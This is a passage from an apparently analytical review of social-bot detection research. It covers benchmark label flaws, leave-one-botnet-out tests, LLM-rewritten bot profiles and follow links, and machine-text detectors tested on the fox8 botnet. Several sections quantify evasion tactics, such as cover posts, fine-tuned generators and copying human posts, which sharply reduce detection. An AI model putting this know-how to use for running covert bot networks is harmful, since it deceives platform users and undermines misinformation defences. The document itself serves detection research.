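Human annotators also have trouble identifying bots. For *MISBOT*, a misinformation dataset, 300 reliable annotators correctly labeled 94% of a set of test accounts. Yet *How Do Social Bots Participate in Misinformation Spread?* (2024) reports that their agreement was only 0.43, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The test accounts were evidently easier to label than the rest.

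### Rules with one question

In *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023) tested how accurately bots could be detected on benchmark datasets using very little information. They trained decision trees, which classify accounts through a series of yes-or-no questions, and allowed at most four questions per account. Ten of the benchmarks had published results for comparison, and on seven of these the trees came within five percentage points of the best accuracy.

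On the Cresci-2017 benchmark, a rule that labels an account human if it has ever tweeted the word "earthquake", and a bot otherwise, is 98% accurate. The human accounts came from an earlier project on detecting natural disasters through Twitter, so all of them had used the word. A second rule, based on whether the account has liked more than 16 tweets, is also 98% accurate.

A text-based detector could thus score 97% on Cresci-2017 without learning anything about spam. Cover posts would not affect it unless they mentioned an earthquake. Nobody has shown that RoBERTa relied on the word "earthquake", but its score does not rule this out.

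On TwiBot-20, the best single feature is whether Twitter has verified the account. Using this feature alone gives 82% accuracy and an F1 of 0.86, while RoBERTa's accuracy is 75.5%. Feng and colleagues labelled every verified account human. They also collected accounts by starting from 40 well-known users and following their connections outwards, which brings in many verified accounts. A detector that uses only posts has no access to verification status, so part of its deficit on TwiBot-20 has nothing to do with what the bots post.

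These simple rules do not seem to describe bots in general, because they carry over poorly from one dataset to another. Hays and colleagues trained random forests on only four counts: followers, accounts followed, tweets, and lists that include the account. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of bots caught and the share of humans correctly identified. Guessing scores 0.5. A forest trained on Cresci-2017 scored 0.94 on that dataset but 0.59 on TwiBot-20. A forest trained on TwiBot-20 scored 0.52 on Cresci-2017, and one trained on nine datasets together scored 0.55 on TwiBot-20.

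De Nicola, Petrocchi and Pratelli (2025) report a more hopeful result in *On the efficacy of old features for the detection of new bots*. Features of an account's profile and timeline that need little computation, some of them first used for older bots, still worked well on datasets released in 2018 and 2019. However, one group of bots openly declared itself automated, and many of the human accounts were verified or belonged to celebrities. The data also date from July 2020, well before operators had ChatGPT.

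### Bots of a kind missing from the training data

Randomly dividing accounts into training and test sets usually puts members of the same botnet in both, which makes detection easier. In *LOBO* ("leave one botnet out"), Echeverría, De Cristofaro and colleagues (2018) measured detection without this advantage by training on every type of bot except one, then testing on the missing type.

One test used 500 accounts from each type of bot and an equal total of human accounts, and was repeated 100 times for each type. With all types in the training data, the classifier was about 94% accurate. When one type was left out of training, the classifier detected an average of 57.5% of that type. It used 30 features, such as follower counts, numbers of links and hashtags, tweet length, and how much an account's tweets differ from one another, but none that recorded which words the tweets contained.

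The classifier did worst on a group from Cresci-2017, catching 0.7% of its accounts. The paper's text describes the group as the political retweeters, but its group number and size of 3,320 accounts match the app promoters, who posted mostly harmless tweets. Mixing may not explain the low rate, because the classifier also caught only 2.0% of a group that spammed job offers, one of the crudest in the dataset. Adding 32 examples of the first group to the training data raised its detection rate to 95%, and 16 examples did the same for the job spammers.

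Some bots stayed hard to detect. Among those that had approached decoy accounts set up by researchers, the share caught rose only from 80% to 84% after 256 examples, apparently because their features overlapped with those of real users.

The job spammers show that a detector can miss almost all of a blatant campaign simply because its training data contained nothing like it. Low scores on new bots therefore don't necessarily mean that the bots have become better at hiding.

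TwiBot-22 includes a milder version of the test. Feng and colleagues trained detectors on one of ten communities, such as the accounts around Barack Obama or Lady Gaga, and tested them on another. BotRGCN had the best average. GAT was more accurate than a version of Echeverría's classifier on the ordinary test but did worse than it across communities.

### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Accuracy on TwiBot-20 has almost stopped improving. The best accuracy in the 2022 comparison was 86.9%. *RABot* (2026), a graph-based detector, reached 87.9%, with an F1 of 0.88. It beat the strongest earlier detector in its comparison by 0.66 points, or about eight accounts in a test set of roughly 1,180. Label errors may be limiting accuracy, though the benchmark results alone cannot confirm this.

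BotUmc, which uses text, metadata and the follow graph, has an accuracy of 72.7% and an F1 of 0.59 on TwiBot-22. Its accuracy is only two percentage points higher than that of labeling every account human. These figures imply that it catches about two thirds of the bots and wrongly flags about a quarter of the humans. In the same tests, a new run of RoBERTa on text alone had an accuracy of 71.9% and an F1 of 0.16, close to its 2022 result.

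Some recent scores look better because the researchers changed the proportion of bots. *Improving Fake Profile Detection Through Multimodal Learning and Research-Guided Feature Integration* (2026) reports F1 scores between 0.71 and 0.72 on a sample of TwiBot-22 with equal numbers of bots and humans. A detector with a precision and recall of 0.72 on that sample would have an F1 of about 0.60 on the official test set, close to BotRGCN's score. The study also found that account metadata provided most of the useful information, while text and images added little. It suggests this may be because TwiBot-22 includes bots that can write plausible posts.

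Veit and Lones (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Transformer Models in Social Bot Detection*, came to a similar result on samples of 1,000 TwiBot-22 accounts. Given only metadata written out as text, BERT was 75.9% accurate and RoBERTa 77.0%. Adding each account's three most recent tweets left BERT's accuracy unchanged and lowered RoBERTa's by 1.5 points. If a tenth of a bot's posts are malicious, there is a 73% chance that none of the three is, so the experiment doesn't show what a longer timeline would add.

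Zhao and Qi gave a language model each account's metadata and up to 20 of its recent tweets. They compared it with MAG-Bot, which splits the job among several copies of a model, each with a different role. Of the 585 accounts in their test set, 72% were bots. The single model caught 60% of the bots but also flagged 45% of the humans, while MAG-Bot caught 83% of the bots and flagged about 60% of the humans. MAG-Bot's accuracy was 70.2%, lower than the 72.0% from calling every account a bot. The best conventional classifier reached 73.3%, only 1.3 percentage points above that baseline.

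Zhao and Qi attribute many of the single model's misses to its tendency to classify accounts with a coherent persona as human. Their example is an account with a plausible name, based in Tel Aviv, with nine collected tweets that thank a colleague and announce a new paper. The single model classified it as human, while MAG-Bot classified it as a bot, matching the benchmark's label. The account could be a well-disguised bot. It could just as easily be a researcher who seldom tweets, in which case the label is wrong and MAG-Bot's error was scored as correct.

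### Whether the decline comes from mixing

Feng and colleagues believe that cover posts weaken text-based methods. They attribute the detectors' average drop of 2.7 points from TwiBot-20 to TwiBot-22 more generally to bots that keep getting better at disguising themselves. Both explanations are plausible, but the benchmarks don't test either. None of the datasets labels which posts are cover and which are malicious, so nobody can check whether detectors miss more of the bots with a low share of malicious posts.

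Text-based detectors do well even on the best documented cases of mixing. Cresci-2017 includes political retweeters and app promoters that surrounded their promotion with harmless tweets, yet RoBERTa and T5 score higher on it than on any other dataset. Each of these groups promoted one thing in similar words, while the human accounts tweeted about earthquakes, so the detectors could still tell them apart by their text.

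The benchmarks also differ in the amount of text per bot. In the copies that Feng and colleagues used, Cresci-2017 has about 350 tweets per bot and TwiBot-22 has about 50. If a detector averages independent posts, cutting the text to a seventh reduces the separation by a factor of about 2.6, even if the share of malicious posts stays the same. The amount of text cannot be the main reason for the low scores on TwiBot-20, which has up to 200 recent tweets per account.

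The benchmarks could also understate the damage from mixing. A bot with a few malicious posts among many believable ones shows few of the signs that TwiBot-20's annotators looked for, so they may well have labelled it human. A detector that made the same mistake would then be scored as correct.

Harmless posts may account for much of the decline in detection performance, or for very little. Comparing different datasets cannot show how much, because the accounts, the labels and the amount of text all differ. A test has to keep the same accounts and labels and change only the posts.

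## Experiments that change what bots post

Several experiments have kept the accounts and labels fixed and changed only what the accounts post or do. If the same detector then performs worse, the change caused the drop. Comparisons between datasets cannot establish this. But most of these experiments rewrote the bots' text, whereas adding harmless posts leaves the malicious text unchanged.

### How rewriting differs from mixing

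An operator can rewrite a malicious post to give the same message in less suspicious words. In the statistical model, this lowers *d*, the average score of a malicious post compared with a genuine one. Mixing in harmless posts instead lowers ε, the share of posts that are malicious, and leaves *d* unchanged.

The two changes are equivalent for a detector that averages its scores, because its separation depends on the product of ε and *d*, but they have very different effects on a detector that searches for a single extreme post. Suppose a bot has ten malicious posts among 200, with *d* = 4. The operator can either reword all ten so that *d* falls to 2, or replace five of them with harmless posts. As before, each rule wrongly flags 1% of genuine accounts.

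| Bot with 200 posts | Caught by averaging | Caught by the extreme-post rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ten malicious posts, *d* = 4 | 69% | Over 99% |
| All ten reworded, *d* = 2 | 18% | 27% |
| Five replaced by cover posts, *d* = 4 | 18% | 98% |

A rewriting experiment measures how much a detector depends on the wording of malicious posts. Its results predict the effect of mixing in harmless posts only for detectors that average across an account's posts.

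### Matching the surface of human posts

Katyal (2026), in *Account-history features for social bot detection in the era of large language models*, used a public dataset of 2,432 Twitter accounts that reviewers had labelled by hand, 1,045 of them as bots. The dataset includes each account's profile and one sampled tweet.

Katyal's content classifier is a random forest that uses twelve simple features of the profile description and the tweet, such as length and the number of links, hashtags and exclamation marks. None of these features depends on which words the text contains. On 730 held-out accounts, its AUC was 0.842.

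Katyal then altered the tweets of the bots among those 730 accounts. A program reduced the numbers of links, hashtags and mentions to levels typical of human tweets, and removed runs of capital letters and repeated punctuation. The AUC fell to 0.785 and F1 fell from 0.733 to 0.644. The program was meant to imitate a language model but did not use one, and it left the phrasing and topic of the tweets unchanged. Katyal therefore considers the result a low estimate of how much a real model could weaken detection.

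To get a high estimate of how much changing bots' posts could weaken detection, Katyal replaced the bots' feature values with values drawn from human accounts, without producing any text. The AUC fell to 0.466, which the paper describes as well below chance. But with 314 bots and 416 humans in the test, the AUC from guessing would typically miss 0.5 by about 0.02, so 0.466 is not far from what guessing could produce. An AUC near 0.5 is also to be expected, since the classifier received the same kind of numbers for bots as for humans. The result doesn't show how well a detector that reads the words themselves would do.

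The experiment also has a severity setting. At a severity of 0.5, the program alters the tweets of about half the bots and leaves the others unchanged. The AUC at that setting was 0.817, close to the midpoint between 0.842 and 0.785, because the AUC for a group of bots is the average over its members. Severity is different from the malicious share, since each account had only one tweet and so could not become more or less diluted.

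A second classifier used only account metadata, such as account age and follower counts. Its AUC was 0.977 in cross-validation, where each account is used for testing in turn. On the 730 accounts, its AUC stayed at 0.981 however Katyal changed the tweets, because none of its 24 features depends on a tweet.

The high score depends heavily on the choice of accounts. Twitter had verified 46% of the human accounts and about 1% of the bots, so a rule that used verification alone would have an AUC of about 0.73. The geometric mean of the follower counts was close to 10,000 for humans and under 200 for bots. Telling well-known people from obscure bots is easier than telling ordinary users from bots. The data also date from 2017 and 2018, before X began selling verification. Results from this dataset don't show whether account history could make up for weak text on a more ordinary set of accounts.

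### Profile descriptions and follow links

Feng and colleagues used language models to rewrite bots' posts in an experiment on TwiBot-20. In the same study, they built five detectors from each of three large language models. One detector used account metadata, one used text and one used both. The other two also used details of the accounts that the target followed or that followed it. The researchers then combined the five detectors' predictions by vote.

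After fine-tuning on 1,000 accounts, the version built on ChatGPT was 81.2% accurate with metadata alone and 86.2% accurate with metadata and text. The vote of all five was 89.9% accurate, with an F1 of 0.915. On a sample of 340 accounts from TwiBot-22, it was 76.9% accurate.

Feng and colleagues write that they rewrote the bots' posts, but the prompts printed in their paper are for rewriting an account's profile description, and the printed examples also read like descriptions. The text detector's prompt also contains only descriptions, so the published scores may not come from the vote over an account's posts that the paper describes. This matters for mixing because an account has only one description, and adding harmless posts does not dilute it.

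Two models, Llama 2 and ChatGPT, each rewrote the descriptions in four ways. The most effective method repeatedly revised a description using scores from a separate classifier. In other tests, the models chose accounts for the bot to follow or stop following. The table gives the accuracy of three detectors when the models used the most effective rewriting method, when they both added and removed follows, and when they combined the two.

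| Change to the bots | RoBERTa, text only | BotRGCN, with follow graph | Vote of language-model detectors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 75.5% | 73.7% | 89.9% |
| Descriptions rewritten by Llama 2 | 65.0% | 72.2% | 85.0% |
| Descriptions rewritten by ChatGPT | 64.9% | 70.2% | 88.6% |
| Follow links changed by Llama 2 | Not applicable | 59.6% | 86.8% |
| Follow links changed by ChatGPT | Not applicable | 63.2% | 87.8% |
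| Both changed by Llama 2 | 65.0% | 57.1% | 85.0% |
| Both changed by ChatGPT | 64.9% | 64.1% | 89.4% |

The paper's headline figure is that these changes lowered the performance of existing detectors by up to 29.6%. That is the relative fall in BotRGCN's F1, from 0.766 to 0.539, after Llama 2 changed the follow links without rewriting any text. New descriptions lowered BotRGCN's accuracy by at most 3.5 points, while new follow links lowered it by up to 14. This counts against the idea that detectors can rely on the follow graph when bots manipulate their text. But BotRGCN was already weaker than usual before these changes, since it had reached 85.8% on the same benchmark in the 2022 comparison.

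The ten-point fall in the text-only column should also be read with caution. Feng and colleagues label this detector BotPercent in the table of rewriting results, but its starting scores are the ones they report elsewhere for RoBERTa, which match RoBERTa's scores in the 2022 comparison. The starting scores were probably copied from that comparison, while the scores after rewriting came from new runs.

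One row supports this suspicion. After another of Llama 2's rewriting methods, accuracy fell from 75.5% to 68.9% but F1 rose from 0.731 to 0.737. If the detector was the same and only the bots' descriptions changed, every new mistake would be a bot classified as human, which would lower F1 whether it was calculated for bots or for humans. So part of the ten points may come from a difference between two versions of the detector. The rewriting probably did hurt detection, because accuracy fell with all eight combinations of model and method, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

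The vote of language-model detectors never lost more than about five points. One of its members, which used metadata and text, did slightly better on descriptions that ChatGPT had rewritten than on the originals (87.9% against 86.2% for one method). Feng and colleagues suggest that a model may recognise its own output. However, the detectors' confidence became less reliable. The average gap between their confidence and their accuracy was around 0.2 before the changes, and it grew by 28% when the bots had both new descriptions and new follow links.

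The rewriting models also overused the word "regular" and translated a Spanish description into English. They turned another short description, "Money is the anthem of success", into the profile of a newspaper reporter in London, apparently borrowed from one of the human examples in the prompt. GPT-4 compared the originals with the new versions and judged that most had kept their content. This one clearly had not, and evading detection helps a bot little if it loses its message.

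### Adding one post to a history

The experiment closest to mixing harmless posts with malicious ones comes from outside research on Twitter bots. *ROBAD* (He, Ahamad and Kumar, 2025) tested detectors that take a user's posts in order and classify the user. Its data covered 794 Wikipedia editors, half of them vandals whom administrators had removed, and 3,940 Yelp reviewers, about half of whom Yelp's software had flagged as fraudulent. Each history contained at most the user's 20 latest edits or reviews, with a median of 15 on Wikipedia and 9 on Yelp.

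He and colleagues added one post, generated by either PETGEN or Llama, to the end of a post history and ran the detectors again. They had built PETGEN earlier to mislead this kind of detector. The table shows F1 before and after.

| Detector | Wikipedia: before, PETGEN, Llama | Yelp: before, PETGEN, Llama |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recurrent network over posts | 0.658, 0.605, 0.628 | 0.675, 0.641, 0.628 |
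| TIES, adapted from a Facebook model | 0.666, 0.591, 0.581 | 0.683, 0.661, 0.659 |
| BERT with a second network over posts | 0.582, 0.573, 0.570 | 0.601, 0.587, 0.571 |
| ROBAD | 0.701, 0.695, 0.697 | 0.708, 0.700, 0.682 |

Dilution alone can't explain the larger falls. Suppose a vandal with fifteen malicious edits adds one neutral edit. The malicious share falls from 1 to 0.94, and a detector that averages loses only about 3% of its separation. Yet the F1 of TIES on Wikipedia fell by 13% of its value when Llama wrote the added post.

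The added posts may have worked like the good words added to spam, by giving the detector evidence that the user was harmless. Or these detectors may be unstable and react to almost any change in a sequence. He and colleagues report earlier work of their own that favours instability. When they copied one of a user's past posts to the end of the sequence, F1 fell by 12.67%. A copy of a vandal's own edit gives no evidence of harmlessness, so the detector's sensitivity to the sequence itself must have played a part.

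ROBAD, their own detector, trains on both original and altered histories, and learns to represent the two versions of a user in nearly the same way. Its F1 on Wikipedia barely changed. Without that part of the training, F1 fell from 0.690 to 0.652 with PETGEN's post and to 0.619 with Llama's. So the training helped, at least against a manipulation it had covered. The Wikipedia dataset is small, however. Each test fold (the fifth of the users held out in each round) has about 159 users, so one or two of them could change F1 by 0.01.

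This experiment lowers the malicious share only slightly and only once, so it cannot show what happens when harmless posts outnumber malicious ones, as they did for the app promoters in Cresci-2017.

### Evolving a sequence of actions

Some detectors don't use the text of posts and instead look for accounts that do the same things in the same order. They encode each action as a letter, for example T for a tweet, R for a retweet and P for a reply. If one account's history is TTRPRRT and another's is PRPRRTT, the longest run they share is RPRRT, which is five actions long. People acting independently rarely share very long runs, but bots that follow the same program often do.

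Cresci, Petrocchi and colleagues (2019), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, tested such a detector against simulated bots. They used a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes to a set of candidates, keeps those that score best, and repeats. Each candidate was a group of simulated accounts with 2,000 actions apiece. A group scored well if the lengths of the runs its members shared matched those among 3,474 human accounts. The team had confirmed that these accounts were human by asking their owners simple questions on Twitter and reading the answers.

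After 20,000 rounds, the overall similarity of the group of simulated bots was within 3% of the human group's. The detector had caught 85.8% of an earlier set of real bots without flagging any humans. It caught 21.0% of the simulated bots and flagged 20% of the humans, so it was no better than guessing. Its F1 fell from 0.923 to 0.298.

Cresci and colleagues add that detectors based on the content of posts also failed, but their figures do not show that the evolved behaviour caused this. One of these detectors was already poor on the real bots, with an F1 of 0.435, and did slightly better on the simulated ones, with 0.480. The other was 49.5% accurate on the simulated bots. The simulated accounts consisted of letters representing actions and had no wording to examine, so the experiment is evidence only about behaviour.

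The simulated bots varied their actions too evenly, a weakness the detector did not test for. Cresci and colleagues measured this with normalised entropy, which is 1 when an account uses every type of action equally often and 0 when it uses only one. An account with 60% tweets, 30% retweets and 10% replies has a value of about 0.82. The human accounts averaged 0.8, while the simulated bots averaged nearly 1.

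The genetic algorithm's scoring rule measured only similarity between accounts, so the algorithm matched that and ignored regularity within each account. Similarly, an operator who adds cover posts until a text score looks normal may change the account's posting rate or range of topics. This is only an analogy, because Cresci and colleagues did not simulate posts.

### Researchers' own accounts

For *Reverse Engineering Socialbot Infiltration Strategies in Twitter* (2014), Freitas, Ghosh and colleagues ran 120 Twitter bots of their own for 30 days. Half posted only retweets and tweets they had copied from other people and presented as their own. The other half also posted synthetic tweets, written by a simple statistical program that chose each word according to what had followed the previous two in a sample of real tweets. Some were garbled, such as "Why isn't go in the morning! night y'all".

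None of the accounts posted anything malicious, so the trial in effect tested whether cover posts alone would attract suspicion.

Twitter suspended 38 of the 120 accounts. Freitas and colleagues found that accounts with synthetic tweets were more likely to be suspended, which they attribute to poor text. But most of the suspended accounts were also among the last thirty or so created, and the last thirty all posted synthetic tweets because they had created the accounts in groups by type. They suggest that Twitter had by then grown suspicious of so many new accounts from the same block of internet addresses. The design cannot separate the two explanations. For the same reason, the low suspension rate among accounts that only copied posts is weak evidence that copied posts protect accounts from suspension.

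The suspensions also distort the comparison of how people responded. Among the accounts that survived, those with synthetic tweets had slightly more followers and many more replies, retweets and other interactions. Freitas and colleagues conclude that users can't tell synthetic tweets from human ones. But the last thirty accounts were also set to be less active, and most of them were suspended, so the surviving accounts with synthetic tweets came mainly from the more active half. Activity explained between 49% and 73% of the variation in follower numbers, depending on which group of users the bots targeted, while the posting method explained between 2% and 12%. The accounts with synthetic tweets may therefore have done better because they posted more often.

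For *Social Bots* (2017), Grimme, Preuss and colleagues worked with a German television station to run 30 Twitter accounts for ten days. Software controlled when the accounts posted and whom they followed, but people wrote the posts, which promoted two harmless, humorous hashtags. Together the accounts gained about 1,350 followers in the eight days the researchers documented.

Grimme and colleagues then submitted the accounts to BotOrNot, later renamed Botometer. The 27 accounts that had stayed active scored between 0.37 and 0.60, with an average of 0.48. Eleven scored above 0.5. They reasonably conclude that the tool could not clearly identify any single account as a bot.

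As a group, however, the bots scored significantly higher than a sample of about 1,200 ordinary accounts, and higher than a sample of German ones. Part of the difference arose because the bot accounts were new. The features for sentiment and for tweet length and variety looked normal for German users, but the grammar features did not. Grimme and colleagues suspect that slang in the hashtag campaign caused this. They point out that using the group difference requires knowing in advance which accounts belong together.

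The trial shows that automation alone can be hard to detect when people write the posts and the software publishes them at the hours a person would. It can't show how much the human-written text helped, because BotOrNot combines over a thousand features, most of them unrelated to wording, and the trial had no matching accounts with machine-written or malicious posts.

### An experiment that varies the malicious share

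No published experiment appears to take known bots, change the proportion of harmless posts in steps and measure detection at each step. Such an experiment would be fairly simple to design, but it needs labels for individual posts, which the usual bot datasets lack. The fox8 botnet could be a starting point, because links to its three websites automatically identify some of the malicious posts, though not the hostile comments or the posts that boosted cryptocurrency accounts.

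A test of mixing would have to vary the malicious share and the number of posts separately, because a longer timeline with the same share gives more evidence to a detector that averages over posts. The human accounts in the test would also need timelines of the same lengths. Otherwise a detector might react to the number of posts, and the result would look like an effect of mixing.

The test would also need at least two kinds of detector, one that averages over an account's posts and one that looks for extreme posts, since the statistical model predicts different results for them. A detector trained on undiluted bots may fail on diluted ones simply because its training data included none, as the job spammers in the LOBO experiment show. Researchers would therefore have to report results both before and after retraining on diluted accounts.

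Experiments should include harmless posts from both real users and language models, because only the generated posts might reveal by their style that the account is a bot.

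## Whether generated cover posts can be recognised

Whether generated cover posts reveal a bot depends on *g*, their average score in the statistical model. In experiments with machine-text detectors, *g* ranges from almost zero to a very clear signal, depending mostly on whether the detector was trained on text like the bot's.

### How machine-text detectors work

A language model writes one word at a time. At each step it gives every possible next word a probability and usually picks one of the likelier ones. Some detectors look for the result of this habit. They run a finished passage through a language model and check how probable each word was. After "The 8.15 train is", a model might give "late" a probability of 0.3 and "haunted" a probability of 0.0001. Their logarithms are −1.2 and −9.2. For a passage of *k* words, the detector averages these logarithms:

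score = (log *p_1* + … + log *p_k*) / *k*

Some detectors use a language model to score how predictable a text is, and a high score suggests that a machine wrote it. GLTR counts how many words were among the model's top 10, 100 or 1,000 guesses. DetectGPT rewords the passage slightly and checks whether it becomes less probable, as machine text usually does. These methods need a threshold but no training examples. They work best when the detector uses the same model that wrote the text, which a bot operator is unlikely to reveal. Binoculars avoids this problem by comparing the predictions of two openly available models.

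Other detectors are trained on examples of human and machine text. A developer collects both and fine-tunes a model such as RoBERTa to tell them apart. The classifier can use any difference between the two collections, including length or the number of emojis, so it usually does much better on text like its training data and may do badly on text from a generator not in that data.

Both approaches struggle with short posts because each word gives only a little evidence. Suppose the average word in a machine text scores 0.2 standard deviations higher than the average word in a human text, and words are independent. A detector that averages over 200 words has an AUC of 0.98, but over ten words its AUC is only 0.67. Many short posts are also phrases that anyone might write. When Yang and Menczer tried OpenAI's detector on tweets, "thank you" and "amen" both scored above 60 out of 100.

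The website for OpenAI's detector accepted only passages of at least 1,000 characters, and the commercial tool GPTZero required 250. Yang and Menczer therefore joined each fox8 bot's tweets into one text, but OpenAI's detector scored most of these texts near zero, which indicates human writing. They suspect this happened because the joined tweets had been written on separate occasions. When they scored the tweets individually, OpenAI's detector gave high scores to the refusals the bots had published by mistake, but its scores for the other tweets ranged from low to high. GPTZero scored almost everything near zero, including the refusals. OpenAI later withdrew its detector because it was unreliable.

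### Single posts, from GPT-2 to fine-tuned models

*TweepFake* (Fagni, Falchi and colleagues, 2020) was the first dataset of machine-written tweets actually posted on Twitter. It contains 25,572 tweets, half from 23 bots that openly imitated particular people and half from the 17 people they imitated. RoBERTa, the best of thirteen detectors, was 89.6% accurate. But GPT-2 had written only 29% of the machine tweets, and most of the others came from older techniques, such as recurrent networks, whose tweets were much easier to detect. The overall figure therefore overstated how well the detectors caught GPT-2's tweets even in 2020, and it is weak evidence about current models.

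Macko, Kopal and colleagues (2024), in *MultiSocial*, built a larger test from 472,097 texts in 22 languages and from five platforms. Seven language models each paraphrased the human posts three times in a row. Detectors trained on this data reached AUCs of up to 0.98, while the predictability methods scored between 0.72 and 0.75. Detectors did worse on a platform they weren't trained on. On Twitter posts, those trained on other Twitter posts had an average AUC of 0.98, but those trained on messages from the chat service Discord averaged only 0.82.

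Repeated paraphrasing may have made generated tweets easier to detect. In *When Detection Fails*, Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) found that a trained detector was 90.0% accurate on tweets that GPT-4o had paraphrased once and 94.0% accurate on tweets it had paraphrased three times. Few operators would have a reason to paraphrase the same post three times, so Dawkins and colleagues also asked models to write tweets from a short description of a topic and a stance. They used both ordinary models and versions fine-tuned on up to 2,000 unrelated tweets.

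Fine-tuning made GPT-4o's tweets harder to recognise. The ordinary model wrote longer tweets than people do and used far more emojis, and fine-tuning almost removed both differences. A RoBERTa detector trained on each model's own output was 99.9% accurate on the ordinary version and 71.6% on the fine-tuned one. Four ready-made detectors, including GPTZero, were between 49% and 52% accurate on the fine-tuned version, which is no better than guessing. In a study with 250 participants, people were right 61% of the time about tweets from the ordinary model and 54% of the time about those from the fine-tuned one.

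*Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2025), however, found that a classifier could usually recognise generated replies. Nine open models wrote replies in the style of real users of X, Bluesky and Reddit, and a BERT classifier trained on the replies was at least 85% accurate for every model. Tuning the prompts and picking the best of twenty candidate replies only lowered its accuracy to 70–80%. Neither fine-tuning nor using a much larger model made the replies more human-like. Replies on X were the hardest to detect.

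Dawkins and colleagues' accuracy of 71.6% falls within Pagan and colleagues' range, but the two studies disagree about fine-tuning. Most of Pagan and colleagues' models were small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and had to imitate individual people, while the tweets hardest to detect in Dawkins and colleagues' study came from GPT-4o writing in a general Twitter style. *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset* (2026) supports Dawkins and colleagues, because its fine-tuned models wrote the posts closest to human ones, while its prompted models stayed detectable. Fine-tuning probably helps a generator pass as human, by an amount that varies with the model and the task.

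Pagan and colleagues also found that replies chosen to look human matched the meaning of the real replies less well. This trade-off matters much less for a cover post, which can be about anything, than for a post that has to deliver a particular message.

### Imitations of real users

Trokhymovych and colleagues came closest to studying cover posts. They generated posts that imitated specific people, then tested their detectors on a real botnet. They started with 73,521 messages in 17 languages, written by 6,326 users in 36 Reddit communities and Telegram channels. A language model wrote a short persona for each user from samples of their conversations. Two open models, Gemma (8 billion parameters) and Qwen (235 billion), then wrote the message that the user might have posted at the same point in the same thread. In half of the conditions, the models also received the five most similar threads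 from the user's past.

This design removes some easy cues. The imitation answers the same thread as the original, so its topic is little help in telling the two apart. The researchers also asked for the same length and replaced typographic marks that are often signs of generated text. They kept the users in the training and test sets separate.

The best classifier, built on the multilingual model XLM-RoBERTa, had an AUC of 0.969 on single messages. The AUC was 0.920 for messages of up to 50 characters and 0.990 for those above 150. It was 0.978 on Gemma's messages and 0.961 on Qwen's, and it fell from 0.986 to 0.953 when the generator had seen the user's past threads. The gap between Gemma and Qwen, the stronger generator, was larger for detectors trained on other data. A classifier trained on MultiSocial had an AUC of 0.81 on Gemma's messages but 0.60 on Qwen's. Model size may not be the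 only reason for the gap, because the two models come from different companies. The Qwen model dates from July 2025, and much stronger models have appeared since.

The test on fox8 used none of that botnet's messages for training. It compared Trokhymovych and colleagues' classifiers with one trained on MultiSocial and with a detector from *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2024; not the team that studied Reddit's bots). That detector was trained on millions of texts, including output from twelve language models. The figures below are AUCs.

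| Detector | Data like its training data | Single fox8 messages | fox8 accounts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Binoculars | Not trained | 0.550 | 0.688 |
| Trained on MultiSocial | 0.974 | 0.582 | 0.744 |
| Sun and colleagues' detector | 0.999 | 0.620 | 0.861 |
| Trained on imitations, XLM-RoBERTa | 0.969 | 0.714 | 0.972 |
| Trained on imitations, Gemma 3 | 0.964 | 0.722 | 0.941 |
| Trained on imitations, multilingual BERT | 0.961 | 0.720 | 0.989 |

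Every trained detector did far worse on fox8's messages than on data similar to its training data. Trokhymovych and colleagues conclude that training on paraphrased or polished posts prepares a detector poorly for real bots, and the table supports this. Wrong labels may also have lowered the scores in the third column, because the test counts every message from a fox8 bot as machine-written, and Yang and Menczer could not establish how much of the botnet's text ChatGPT wrote.

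The last column is based on the average score of each account's messages. The AUC of 0.989 comes from the best of three similar classifiers, and nobody could have predicted from their single-message scores which would do best. A fairer estimate of this approach's performance on fox8 is 0.94 to 0.99.

About 4.2% of the real text in the training data consisted of links, compared with 0.6% of the generated text, so a classifier may have learned that links are a sign of a human. The fox8 posts known to be malicious are those that linked to the botnet's three websites, so a classifier that learned this may have caught the bots mainly through their harmless posts.

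### What averaging gains and copied posts remove

With 20 messages per account, the multilingual BERT classifier reached an AUC of about 0.97. An AUC of 0.72 on single messages corresponds to a separation of 0.82 standard deviations, so twenty independent messages would give an AUC of 0.995. About ten independent messages would give the measured 0.97, which fits a correlation of about 0.05 between the scores of posts by the same account. This is close to the 0.04 assumed earlier to show how a personal style limits the benefit of averaging.

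Averaging scores over an account's posts should also help against fine-tuned models, though Dawkins and colleagues tested only single tweets. They considered detection infeasible when the operator keeps the fine-tuned model private. A detector trained on the ordinary GPT-4o was only 50.5% accurate on tweets from the fine-tuned version, so averaging its scores would not help. However, a detector trained on a fine-tuned version of Llama, a different model, was 67% accurate on the same tweets. That is poor for a single post, but averaging over 20 posts per account, with the same correlation as on fox8, would give an AUC of about 0.98. This estimate is optimistic because both models were trained on the same tweets, and an operator's private model would probably differ more.

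This assumes that a machine wrote most of the account's posts. If an operator copies some of them from real people, the separation falls in proportion to the share that is still generated. The table starts from the AUC of 0.97 for 20 messages and applies the normal model. The last column gives the share of bots caught when the detector wrongly flags 1% of people.

| Share of the 20 posts that a machine wrote | AUC | Bots caught |
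| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 0.97 | 63% |
| Half | 0.83 | 16% |
| A quarter | 0.68 | 5% |
| A tenth | 0.57 | 2% |

Collecting more posts would barely help in the last row, because even an unlimited number with the same correlation would raise the AUC only to about 0.6. Flagging the single most suspicious post would not help either, since one short message gives weak evidence.

The fox8 bots' many retweets also repeat human text. The platform marks retweets, so they are easy to exclude, as Yang and Menczer did, but it does not mark posts copied from strangers.

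TRACE-Bot, the detector by Wang and colleagues, scores each tweet with two predictability methods, Fast-DetectGPT (a version of DetectGPT that needs less computation) and GLTR. For each account it records the mean, the spread, the highest and lowest scores, and the share of tweets above a threshold. It combines these figures with the account's profile, its sequence of actions and a language model's summary of its text, and reaches 98.46% accuracy on fox8. The machine-text scores probably contributed little to that accuracy, since Fast-DetectGPT alone had an AUC of 0.67 when Trokhymovych and colleagues tested it on the fox8 accounts. The human accounts in the dataset also come from collections made years before the botnet, so profile details such as follower counts may separate the two groups for reasons unrelated to generated text.

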